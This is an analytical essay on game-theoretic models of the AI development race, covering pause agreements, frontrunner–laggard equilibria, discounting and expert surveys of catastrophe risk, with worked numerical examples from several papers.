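Authors use "pause" to mean at least three different things. Here, M is a developer's average payoff from a safe race, (V + (n − 1)L)/n, and q is a risk lower than p.

| What the developers agree to | Value to each of them |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds the technology | 0 |
| Everyone builds it slowly, at risk q | (1 − q)M − qD |
| The race stops, then resumes at risk q | δ[(1 − q)M − qD] |

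The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 received after the pause. Building slowly also takes time, so the middle row should, strictly speaking, be discounted too, but several models leave this out.

Some proposals combine these. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, halt AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the plan, write that the economy would still double roughly every year during the slowdown, and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

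### If nobody ever builds it

A permanent halt is the simplest case to model, but few people propose exactly that. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Such a ban might last five years or for ever, so estimating its value requires a view on how soon the consensus would come.

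Bostrom also argues that the world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people alive now, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If p is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it at once raises their life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any p below 97%.

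The formula is the same one that gives a threshold of 10%, and only the payoffs differ. Success brings 1,360 extra years and a catastrophe takes away 40, so V/(V + D) = 1,360/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, and anyone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because of them will put D far higher.

His numbers also assume that people get the longer life whoever builds the technology, so L equals V. In that case a race and a lone project are worth the same to each person, the middle range disappears, and the number of developers doesn't affect what they want. In the earlier example, developers value a binding agreement largely because winning is worth so much more to them than a rival's safe success.

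### If everyone builds slowly

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states compete for a safe win worth 1. A state that "pauses" carries on building with complete safety and can still win. A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which costs C. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a racing state beats a pausing one 82% of the time, as it does at one of the paper's settings. The formulas then give these ranges:

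- **C below 1.6:** each state races even if the other pauses.
- **C between 1.6 and 8.9:** each pauses if the other does.
- **C above 8.9:** each pauses whatever the other does.

If a pause meant building nothing, a 15% risk would require a catastrophe cost of at least 5.7 before assurance was enough. The threshold here is only 1.6 because a state that pauses still has a 50% chance of winning the prize, so it gains less by breaking away. The last range exists because a careful state still has an 18% chance of beating a reckless one, and its AI would be safe if it won.

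Both states do better under a binding agreement at every level of risk, because each gets 0.5 if both go slowly and only 0.425 − 0.15C if both race. (A mutual slowdown is also always better in the RAND model.) This result holds because the model attaches no penalty to waiting. If a win after a slowdown were worth 20% less, both states would prefer racing when C was below about 0.17.

The effect of extra competitors also depends on what a pause means. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain, and their formulas support this when extended to n equal states, which the paper doesn't do. The value of C above which a mutual pause needs only assurance rises from 1.6 with two states to 3.1 with five and 3.7 with ten. When a pause means a slow race, each of ten states has only a 10% chance of winning, so it gains a lot by sprinting. When a pause means that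 nobody builds, it is worth 0 to every developer regardless of how many there are, and the corresponding threshold doesn't change.

Fudenberg and Koh put a price on going slowly, in the form of lost growth. If safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed and racing carries a constant hazard, both firms do better to advance only as fast as that research when

hazard > (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced. If safety research moves at half speed, any hazard above 5% a year makes the slower pace better. If it moves at four fifths of full speed, the threshold falls to 2%, because the firms give up less growth.

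### If the race resumes later

A temporary halt is worth having if

**δ[(1 − q)M − qD] > (1 − p)M − pD**.

Suppose there are five developers, with V = 1, L = 0 and D = 1, and a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Racing now is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 to each developer. Racing after the pause is worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.14 before discounting. Each developer gains from the pause if δ is above 0.08/0.14, or about 0.57. A developer that discounts the future at 10% a year would accept a pause of almost six years, and one that discounts at 3% would accept almost nineteen.

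If D is 9, as in the earlier examples, racing now is worth −0.72 and racing later is worth −0.26. Developers would then welcome any delay, and when the pause ended they would rather extend it than resume racing.

The agreement still has to bind when D is 1. A developer that built during the pause would have an expected utility of 0.8, compared with at most 0.14 from waiting for the race to resume, so the prospect of a safer race later does little to reduce the incentive to build now.

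Estimates of how much a pause would lower the risk are largely guesswork, but Gan has simulated the effect for two countries that stop capability research and continue safety research. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to his probabilities, with V = 1, L = 0, D = 1 and an equal chance of winning, and treat each extra year of pause as a year's delay.

| Length of pause | Probability of catastrophe | Value of the race that follows | Yearly discount factor needed to add the last 12 months |
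|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | −0.70 | – |
| 12 months | 27% | 0.10 | any |
| 24 months | 7% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 0.48 | 0.97 |

A country that discounts at 10% a year has a discount factor of 0.91, so it would want the third year of pause but not the fourth. Most of the pause's benefit in this scenario comes from the first year, mainly because racing starts out so dangerous. The starting risk is again based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

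Computing power keeps growing during the pause he models, so development is much faster afterwards. A leader that never pauses takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause, the same progress takes 3.6 months. The benefits therefore arrive about 22 months late rather than 36, but developers and governments would have very little time to react to problems after the restart.

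The fall in risk also depends on whether the second country keeps building after the first finishes. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the danger stops when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can prevent later disasters. If the second country carries on to the end with its own, slower safety programme, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%. In that case, the countries would also need an agreement about what happens after the pause.

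### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom's figures give a simple rule for how long people alive today should want to wait. If life expectancy is 40 years, about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay and misses the chance of a much longer life. Another year is worth waiting if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about (1 − p)/40. At a risk of 20%, that is roughly two percentage points. (The rule follows from his assumptions but is not stated in this form in the paper.)

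This helps explain Bostrom's finding that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that another year can't reduce it by two points, and if progress is very slow, no year reduces it by that much. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, and even these are usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

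Discounting can lengthen the wait in Bostrom's model, but it makes a pause less attractive in the race formula with D = 1. His prize is centuries of extra life, mostly far in the future, while death in a catastrophe would come soon, so a higher discount rate shrinks the prize more than the loss. In the race formula, the prize and the catastrophe both arrive when the race ends, so discounting shrinks them equally. Bostrom finds that impatience can favour an earlier launch if success also makes life much better straight away.

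Researchers also disagree about when a short pause would do the most good. Bostrom suggests that, under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start of the final stretch of development lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of danger, by 0.117. If the chance of catastrophe were 75%, as in Gan's scenario for a single developer racing at full speed, that would lower it to about 72%. Moving the idle computing power into safety research increases the reduction in hazard to 0.255, which would lower the chance to about 68%. A month's pause taken later helps less, and after about month 16 it makes matters worse.

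A late pause does harm in that scenario because the most advanced system is already dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that the new safety knowledge could make safer. *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that systems are dangerous only while somebody is improving them. The case for pausing late is stronger if developers can keep a finished AGI contained, or if safety researchers learn much more from working with powerful systems than with weak ones.

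## Who gains from a pause when one side is ahead?

Most of the calculations so far gave every developer the same chance of winning. A lead changes what each side gives up by stopping and what it could gain by breaking a pause. Roussel and colleagues model both effects for two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that compete to build ASI. (Their paper is a preprint and has not been through peer review.)

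In this model, a paused state keeps building with complete safety, while a racing state accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The paper takes the 15% figure from surveys of AI researchers.

### How a lead affects the chance of winning

The model has four inputs:

- **The capability gap, Δ**, is the frontrunner's lead, which combines computing power, research progress and GDP.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ**, sets how much luck affects the result.
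- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C**, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.

In the V, L and D notation, V is 1, L is 1 − W and D is C.

If both states pause or both race, the frontrunner wins with probability

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

This is the logistic function from earlier, with k = 1/σ. Racing raises a state's chances as much as 0.15 of extra capability would, because each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. With σ at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the frontrunner a 73% chance. That rises to 92% if only the frontrunner races and falls to 38% if only the laggard does.

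### When each state would pause

Suppose the laggard pauses. Let s be the safety level of a racing state (0.85 here), and let B = (1 − s)/σ be the boost from racing.

1. If the frontrunner also pauses, it wins with probability f. A safe win is worth W more than a safe loss, so pausing is worth fW more than losing for certain.
2. If the frontrunner races, its chance of winning rises to f_R. But winning is now worth only W − (1 − s)(1 + C) more than a safe loss, because with probability 1 − s the payoff is −C instead of 1.
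3. Pausing is better if fW > f_R[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)], or (1 − s)(1 + C) > W(1 − f/f_R).
4. The logistic function makes 1 − f/f_R equal to (1 − f)(1 − exp(−B)). The frontrunner therefore pauses if

**C > W(1 − f)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.**

Now suppose the laggard races. Winning by racing is worth sW more to the frontrunner than losing to a racing rival, and winning by pausing is worth a further (1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing lowers the chance of winning, and the same kind of comparison shows that the frontrunner still pauses if

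**C > sW(1 − f)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.**

The laggard's two thresholds are the same with f in place of 1 − f. (An intermediate line in the paper's appendix has an algebraic slip, but its final formulas are correct.)

For equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are those from the previous section, 1.6 for a stable mutual pause and 8.9 for pausing whatever the rival does. If σ is 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser gets 30% of the value of a safe win (W = 0.7), they are 0.8 and 5.9. The paper plots its thresholds as curves, and the values here and below are calculated from its formulas.

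When one state is ahead, the two states' thresholds move in opposite directions. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, racing alone raises that chance only to 98%, which is a small gain for a 15% risk. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance from 10% to 33%.

### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible cases by which outcomes are stable (the Nash equilibria):

- **Preemption:** only a mutual race is stable.
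- **Trust:** a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** only a mutual pause is stable.

The table gives the values of C for each situation, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
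| 60% | below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | never | above 6.9 |
| 75% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |
| 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When the frontrunner has a moderate lead, the laggard is the obstacle to a pause. If the frontrunner's chance of winning is 75% and C is 2, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did. The laggard would race anyway, so the frontrunner races too. This is Preemption but not a prisoner's dilemma, because only the laggard prefers to race whatever the other state does.

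The paper's formulas show that Preemption covers the widest range of C, the cost of catastrophe, when the frontrunner has a 79% chance of winning, although the paper says Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level. At 79%, a race is the only stable outcome for any C below 3.1. When the states are level, a race can persist at a much higher C, up to 8.9, if neither trusts the other to stop.

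Subversion begins at the same 79%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 in speed that a laggard gains by racing. Beyond this point, the frontrunner is far enough ahead to stay careful even if the laggard races. Safe Harmony can hold even if the laggard would race against a racing frontrunner. At 75%, the laggard would do so unless C were above 13.8, but the frontrunner does not want to race once C is above 3.9, so the laggard never faces that choice.

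The paper attributes the new situations, Trust and Subversion, partly to its separate payoff for catastrophe, which lets a state fear catastrophe more than defeat. The enmity parameter e of Armstrong and colleagues already allowed for that, since e = W/(1 + C) describes the same preferences. A C of 1.6 corresponds to an e of 0.39, and a C of 8.9 corresponds to an e of 0.10. The new situations probably arise more because each state must either race or pause, whereas a team in the 2013 model could lower its safety level slightly to keep pace with a rival.

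*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, reads current investment and rhetoric as signs that the United States and China both still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the costs. It suggests that the perceived cost is rising, but doesn't claim that a pause already serves their interests. Its evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but C is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so it may not have risen if governments now value winning more as well.

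### Whom a binding pause favours

In Preemption, both states gain from a binding pause. With W at 1, the frontrunner gains 0.15(f + C) and the laggard gains 0.15(1 − f + C) when a mutual pause replaces a mutual race. If f is 75% and C is 2, those gains are 0.41 and 0.34. The frontrunner gains slightly more because a careful race preserves its lead and removes the risk that its victory ends in disaster.

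In Subversion, the laggard loses. These are the payoffs if f is 90% and C is 2, with the frontrunner's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

Without an agreement, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. A binding pause would remove that risk and raise the frontrunner's payoff from 0.57 to 0.90, but it would lower the laggard's from 0.18 to 0.10. The laggard has no reason to sign because it does better when only its rival pauses.

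The frontrunner gains four times as much from a pause as the laggard loses, so there is room for a deal. If whoever won safely gave the loser 20% of the prize, the laggard would do as well by pausing as by racing, and the frontrunner would still expect 0.74. The deal would fail if nobody could make the winner share the prize.

A halt in which nobody builds ASI suits the frontrunner much less. Both states then get 0, and the frontrunner's lead is worth nothing. With the same 15% risk and W at 1, a binding halt beats a mutual race when C is above the following values:

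| Frontrunner's chance in a race | Halt better for frontrunner | Halt better for laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | C above 2.8 | C above 2.8 |
| 75% | C above 4.3 | C above 1.4 |
| 90% | C above 5.1 | C above 0.6 |

At f = 75% and C = 2, both states would race without an agreement. Both would prefer a slow race, but only the laggard would also accept a halt. Two governments could therefore support "a pause" in public but disagree about whether it should stop development. At f = 90% and C = 2, the laggard would also refuse a halt, because without an agreement it expects 0.18 from racing against a careful frontrunner.

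States give up little by pausing in the paper's model, mainly because a paused state can still win. The assumption that a pause removes all risk matters less. If a paused state's AI still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing added correspondingly less speed, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equals would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0.

### What the uncertainty parameter measures

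A higher σ in the formula only makes the winner harder to predict. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds ASI, and the formula doesn't represent doubt about whether ASI is possible. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless describe σ as that doubt and conclude that it makes a pause more attractive.

Real doubt about whether ASI is possible would not change the thresholds. Suppose ASI turns out to be impossible with probability u, and in that case neither state's payoff depends on what either of them did. Every difference in expected payoff between racing and pausing is then multiplied by 1 − u, so its sign stays the same. Doubt would discourage racing if racing were expensive, because a state might spend the money for nothing, but the model doesn't include that cost.

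The paper's result for σ is similar to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding on the decisiveness of a race, m, which equals 1/σ. A larger role for luck (higher σ, lower m) makes states more careful, but convincing governments that ASI may never arrive would not.

The model assumes racing costs nothing, which also explains why a developer that is far behind keeps racing. Racing raises its chance of winning from 1% to 4% and adds only a 0.6% chance of catastrophe. A small expense would probably be enough to make it stop.

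### Should the laggard stop first?

If the laggard is the obstacle to a pause, it may also have to move first. In the earlier case, where the frontrunner's chance is 75% and C is 2, a race is worth 0.34 to the frontrunner and −0.09 to the laggard.

- **If the frontrunner commits to pausing**, the laggard races, and the frontrunner's payoff falls to 0.22.
- **If the laggard commits to pausing**, the frontrunner pauses too, and they get 0.75 and 0.25.

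Only the laggard can start a pause that the other side will join. It must be unable to break its commitment, however, since it could get 0.33 by secretly racing against a frontrunner that had slowed down. (Roussel and colleagues have both states choose at the same time and don't consider this sequence.)

*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, a forum post, makes a similar argument for a laggard that gives up building altogether. A laggard that can't win, it argues, might as well lose to a leader with time to be careful, and a leader that can't lose might as well take that time. The post gives four conditions for the laggard to stop:

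1. It can't catch up if both sides keep their present speed.
2. The leader won't slow down so much of its own accord that the laggard could overtake it.
3. The laggard would rather lose and survive than see an AI take over.
4. The first to reach some level of capability will control the world, so there is no consolation prize for coming second.

If the laggard pauses, the leader should also pause, provided that it would notice the laggard starting again, that it could then restart and stay ahead, and that no new technical approach could let the laggard catch up in the meantime.

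Neither side has to think that the risk is high, and the laggard needn't be sure that the leader will pause. If it has no chance of winning, any chance of a more careful leader is an improvement. The post accepts that real conditions hold only with some probability, and a formula can show how much that matters. Let π be the laggard's chance of winning, r the chance that the leader pauses in response, and X the reduction in risk if it does. In the V, L and D notation, stopping is better if

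rX(L + D) > (1 − p)π(V − L).

With V = 10, L = −10, D = 30 and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a laggard with a 5% chance of winning should stop if it expects this to lower the risk by more than 4 percentage points. If the leader is only 50% likely to respond, the leader's pause must lower the risk by more than 8 points. A laggard with a 25% chance of winning wouldn't gain even if stopping were certain to remove the whole 20% risk. The post doesn't include this calculation. Heroic losing is therefore a strategy for developers that are very far behind. The laggard in the previous example could pause at 25% without being worse off only because it went on building and kept its chance of winning.

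The third condition may be the hardest to meet between hostile states. If a laggard considers the leader's victory worse than a catastrophe, L + D is negative, and a more careful leader makes things worse from the laggard's point of view. The post suggests that a leader could help by showing that it would treat everyone well after winning, though such a promise is hard to make credible.

The fourth condition conflicts with how companies make money from AI. Stafford and Trager find that if ordinary advances along the way are valuable enough, a laggard will keep doing research however far behind it is, unless the leader gives it something in return for stopping. If those advances are worth little, a distant laggard drops out on its own. Today's AI companies earn large revenues without being first to anything like ASI, so they would need a reason to stop other than having little chance of winning.

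The two proposals also require opposite conditions on the gap between leader and laggard. Stafford and Trager's bargain works only if the laggard is close enough to rejoin the race, whereas in the forum post the leader relaxes only if the laggard is no threat. A laggard that stops on the forum post's terms has no way to enforce a promise about how the leader will slow down or share power.

More competitors make the plan harder, since every developer except the leader has to stop. The post also warns against helping the leader race further ahead to create the conditions for the plan, because this would make the world more dangerous if the laggard didn't stop. The author has since written that they mostly no longer agree with the argument. They now think that AI progress may be too uneven for the plan to work, and that a short pause seems far from enough to solve alignment, the problem of making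 an AI's goals match what people want.

### Are laggards more reckless than leaders?

So far, the laggard has been reckless because it is unlikely to win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, the laggard also understands the technology less well. In the model, two states gain knowledge at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy safely and win. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity, as before.

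A simplified case illustrates the laggard's decision. Suppose the leader has a weaker version with a 19% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster each time it is deployed. The laggard's best version is just as powerful, but the laggard understands it less well, so its chances are 10% and 10%. Suppose also that knowledge grows so slowly that deployments decide the race.

- **If the states are level and both have the safer version**, each deploys it once e is above 0.1.
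- **If one is behind**, it deploys its riskier version once e is above about 0.47. Below that, it prefers to lose.

At e = 0.8, both states deploy in either case. The overall chance of disaster is 28% when one state is behind and 5% when they are level, because the former laggard no longer depends on a technology that it barely understands. At e = 0.3, only the leader deploys when there is a gap, and the risk is about 5% with or without one. (These values are illustrative and don't come from the draft.)

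The draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same pattern more generally, with a gap between developers being more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise the laggard waits, and its catching up would increase the danger. A capable laggard can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

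By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues find close races the most dangerous when capabilities are public. One of their examples is the space race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then tried to launch a satellite in December, failed, and succeeded in January. This shows that a close rival's visible success can make a country hurry, but it is weak evidence about shared dangers because the failed launch harmed nobody else.

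The models differ mainly in what a state can do when the race is level. In the journal article, it chooses how safe to be once, and cutting safety is the only way to get ahead. In the 2022 draft, it can also wait, learn more and hope to reach a safe version first. The draft is the better guide to a close race if developers expect to understand their systems much better within a year, and the journal article is the better guide if they expect the race to end before they learn anything useful.

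Safety research can also bring a laggard back into the race. In one of the draft's examples, with e at 0.3, the laggard stays out when the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, the leader also waits. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would lead both to deploy the version they had been avoiding, and the overall danger would rise. Further improvements would then reduce it. The effect is smaller between bitter enemies, who are already willing to deploy their riskiest versions.

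The draft advises other countries to be cautious about helping a desperate laggard catch up, or helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. It suggests that reducing enmity may work better. In its model, lower enmity never increases the risk, whereas helping a laggard that is too weak to compete could make it strong enough to gamble.

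## How far do the answers depend on beliefs about risk and on the payoffs assumed?

Developers don't know the catastrophe probability p and at best have a range of guesses. In the simplest models, only a developer's average estimate matters, because the value of building alone, (1 − p)V − pD, is linear in p. A developer that thinks the risk could be anything from 1% to 60% can therefore still compare its average estimate with a threshold of 10%.

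With V = 1 and D = 9, as before, a developer that is certain p is 5% expects a payoff of 0.5 from building alone. A developer that thinks p is equally likely to be 0% or 10% expects the same payoff.

A developer's average estimate of p can be far from the value it thinks most likely. If it is 90% confident that p is 1% but sees a 10% chance that p is 60%, its average is 6.9%. A binding pause is better than a race when the average is above 2.2%, so five such developers would all gain from one, even though each thinks the risk is probably 1%.

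This shortcut works only if the payoffs are independent of p. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with no risk and a prize of 0.2, or powerful, with a 20% risk and a prize of 1.8. The average risk of 10% and the average prize of 1 would make building alone worth 0. Its actual value is −0.08, because the prize is largest when the developer is least likely to survive to enjoy it.

The shortcut also fails if several AIs could each cause a catastrophe. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If all ten instead share a risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, that chance is 45%, although each AI's average risk is still 10%.

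Wide uncertainty is also a reason to find out more before building. A developer that thinks p is equally likely to be 0% or 20% gains nothing on average by building alone today. If research could first reveal which figure is right, the developer would build only in the safe case, and its expected utility would rise to 0.5. (All these calculations are illustrative and come from no published model.)

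### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

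AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The mean answer was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A developer that gave every respondent's estimate equal weight should use the mean, since expected utility depends on the average. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the sampled venues.

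Forecasters gave lower figures when asked about a specific death toll. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The experts' medians, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), appear below with the AI Impacts result.

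| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 10% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | 62% |

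If D is nine times V, five developers want no agreement when p is below 2.2%, and they need only assurance when p is above 10%. The LEAP figure for slow progress is below 2.2%. The researchers' median is at the 10% threshold, and their mean is well above it. So even someone who accepts these payoffs can't tell from the available estimates which game the developers are in.

A value for p is useful only with a matching value for D. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changes. But the study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. Combining those probabilities with a value of D that represents human extinction would greatly overstate the danger.

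Some people in the industry give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). That condition matters because a developer deciding whether to race needs to know the risk if there is a race, not the average risk across all possible futures.

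Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He also thinks companies could stop unilaterally and exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In the earlier example where two racing AIs are separate dangers, with V = 10, L = −10 and D = 30, a developer does better to stop once p passes 33%, whatever its rival does. Irving's estimate is above that threshold, so it would support his view in this case. He spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which approached people through its own contacts and heard from a disproportionate number of safety staff.

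The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

### How one model arrives at 15%

Roussel and colleagues give a racing state a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They cite three findings for this:

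- Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.
- Between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.
- In an older survey, respondents gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad result.

The second finding comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It is a share of respondents, not a probability, and its range comes from asking the question in different ways. The 31% covers outcomes much milder than extinction. The 15% is a judgement about where the answer should lie between 5% and 31%, not the result of a formula.

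The judgement is defensible because the surveys ask about AI in general, including futures in which developers are careful. Suppose a researcher thinks a race is 50% likely, and that the risk would be 15% with a race and 5% without one. The researcher would answer 10%, which is the median in the latest survey.

The exact risk figure also matters less than one might expect. For equal rivals in a decisive race, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold would be 2.9 with a 5% risk and 0.6 with a 30% risk. (These values use the paper's formulas, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.) A sixfold increase in the risk lowers the threshold by only 2.3, which is small compared with how much people disagree about how bad extinction would be.

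A higher risk even makes it harder for a state to justify pausing while its rival races. The harm from a catastrophe must then exceed 5.2 at a 5% risk, 8.9 at 15% and 21 at 30% for a pause to be worthwhile. This is because the model gives a racing state extra speed in exact proportion to the safety it gives up, so a state that takes more risk is also more likely to win. If the risk rose because the technology was harder to control, racing would bring no extra speed, and a higher risk would favour a pause in both cases.

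### Can anyone check the estimates?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can test calibration for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, calls a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

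Indirect checks give some reason to doubt these forecasts. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain a 56-year gap. Portfolio also reports that the 2042 estimate has moved steadily closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that respondents reacted too slowly to the evidence, although each round also surveyed different people.

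Agreement between estimates doesn't show that they are well calibrated either. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their overall answer was also 10%. But the models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys, so their answer is hardly independent evidence. Predictions about smaller disasters, such as the 62% in the table, can at least be compared with what happens over the next few decades.

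Polborn uses the atomic bomb to illustrate the problem. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project went on.

Polborn calls this precision "pure fantasy". Any physical model of the explosion put the probability of igniting the atmosphere at either 0 or 1, so the estimate should have reflected how likely the physicists were to have picked the wrong model. They did pick a wrong one later, when the first test of a dry-fuel hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk.

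By the formula V/(V + D), Compton's limit implies that he considered the end of the world more than 300,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. At a risk of 1%, going ahead makes sense only if that ratio is below 99. The project could therefore have followed a very cautious rule and still have taken a risk that the rule forbade. AI developers could make the same mistake by setting a strict limit on p and then relying on an estimate that nobody can test. (Polborn doesn't calculate these ratios.)

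### If developers disagree about the risk

So far, all developers have shared one estimate of p. Suppose instead that each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of concluding that the risk is high enough to stop. The chance that all five conclude this is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, and with ten developers it falls to 11%. For there to be an 80% chance that all five conclude this, each would need a 96% chance of doing so.

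Assuming independence is pessimistic, because developers read the same research and see the same accidents. If shared evidence led all five developers to the same conclusion half the time, and they decided independently the rest of the time, each still with an 80% chance of stopping, all five would stop 56% of the time. Published evidence about the danger can therefore help an agreement even if it doesn't raise any developer's average estimate of the risk.

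Disagreement about the risk also makes building more likely, because the most optimistic developer can go ahead alone. Suppose the true risk is 12%, just above the 10% at which building alone stops being worthwhile. Each of the five developers makes an honest, independent estimate that is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each then has a 34% chance of putting the risk below 10%, and there is an 88% chance that at least one does. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 6%.

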